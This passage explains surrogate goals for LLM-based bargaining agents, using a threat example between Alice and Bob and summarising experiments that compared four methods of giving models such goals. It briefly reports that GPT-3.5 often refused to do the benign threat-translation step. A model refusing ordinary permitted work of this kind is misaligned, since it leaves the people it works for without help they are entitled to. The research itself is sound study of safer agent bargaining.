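A listener could also try to make conflicts less harmful. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice tells the AI agent of a business owner, Bob, that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could tell his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

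Suppose every bound speaker in the demand game at *p* = 0.1 responds to a refusal by burning money instead of fighting. The speaker still gets 0, but the listener's owner gets 2, so the owner's average rises from 1.8 to 2. Unlike a policy of never giving in, this doesn't make the speaker worse off.

Bob has to convince Alice that his agent has the surrogate goal, just as a bound speaker has to convince listeners that he is bound. Even if she believes it, threatening the surrogate goal is no more useful to her than making an ordinary threat, so she may still choose the ordinary, harmful one. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but this could backfire if Alice didn't notice.

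Oesterheld and colleagues used 101 scenarios to test four ways of giving language models a surrogate goal. The first was to explain the goal in the prompt, and the second was to train the model on examples. The third used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to that. The fourth added training for the translation step. The last three methods all made responses to the two kinds of threat much more alike than the first did.

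The multi-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, versus about 9% for the trained models. The models were old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-3.5 often refused to do the translation step.

In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. The researchers had to add instructions against this. Other models seemed inclined never to give in. A speaker's chance of success may therefore depend heavily on the listener's configuration.

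The experiments tested only the agents receiving threats, so they don't show whether real threateners would switch to harmless threats. Surrogate goals also require a speaker who can choose what to threaten. A seller that really can't lower its price has no such choice, and if the buyer refuses, both lose the deal.
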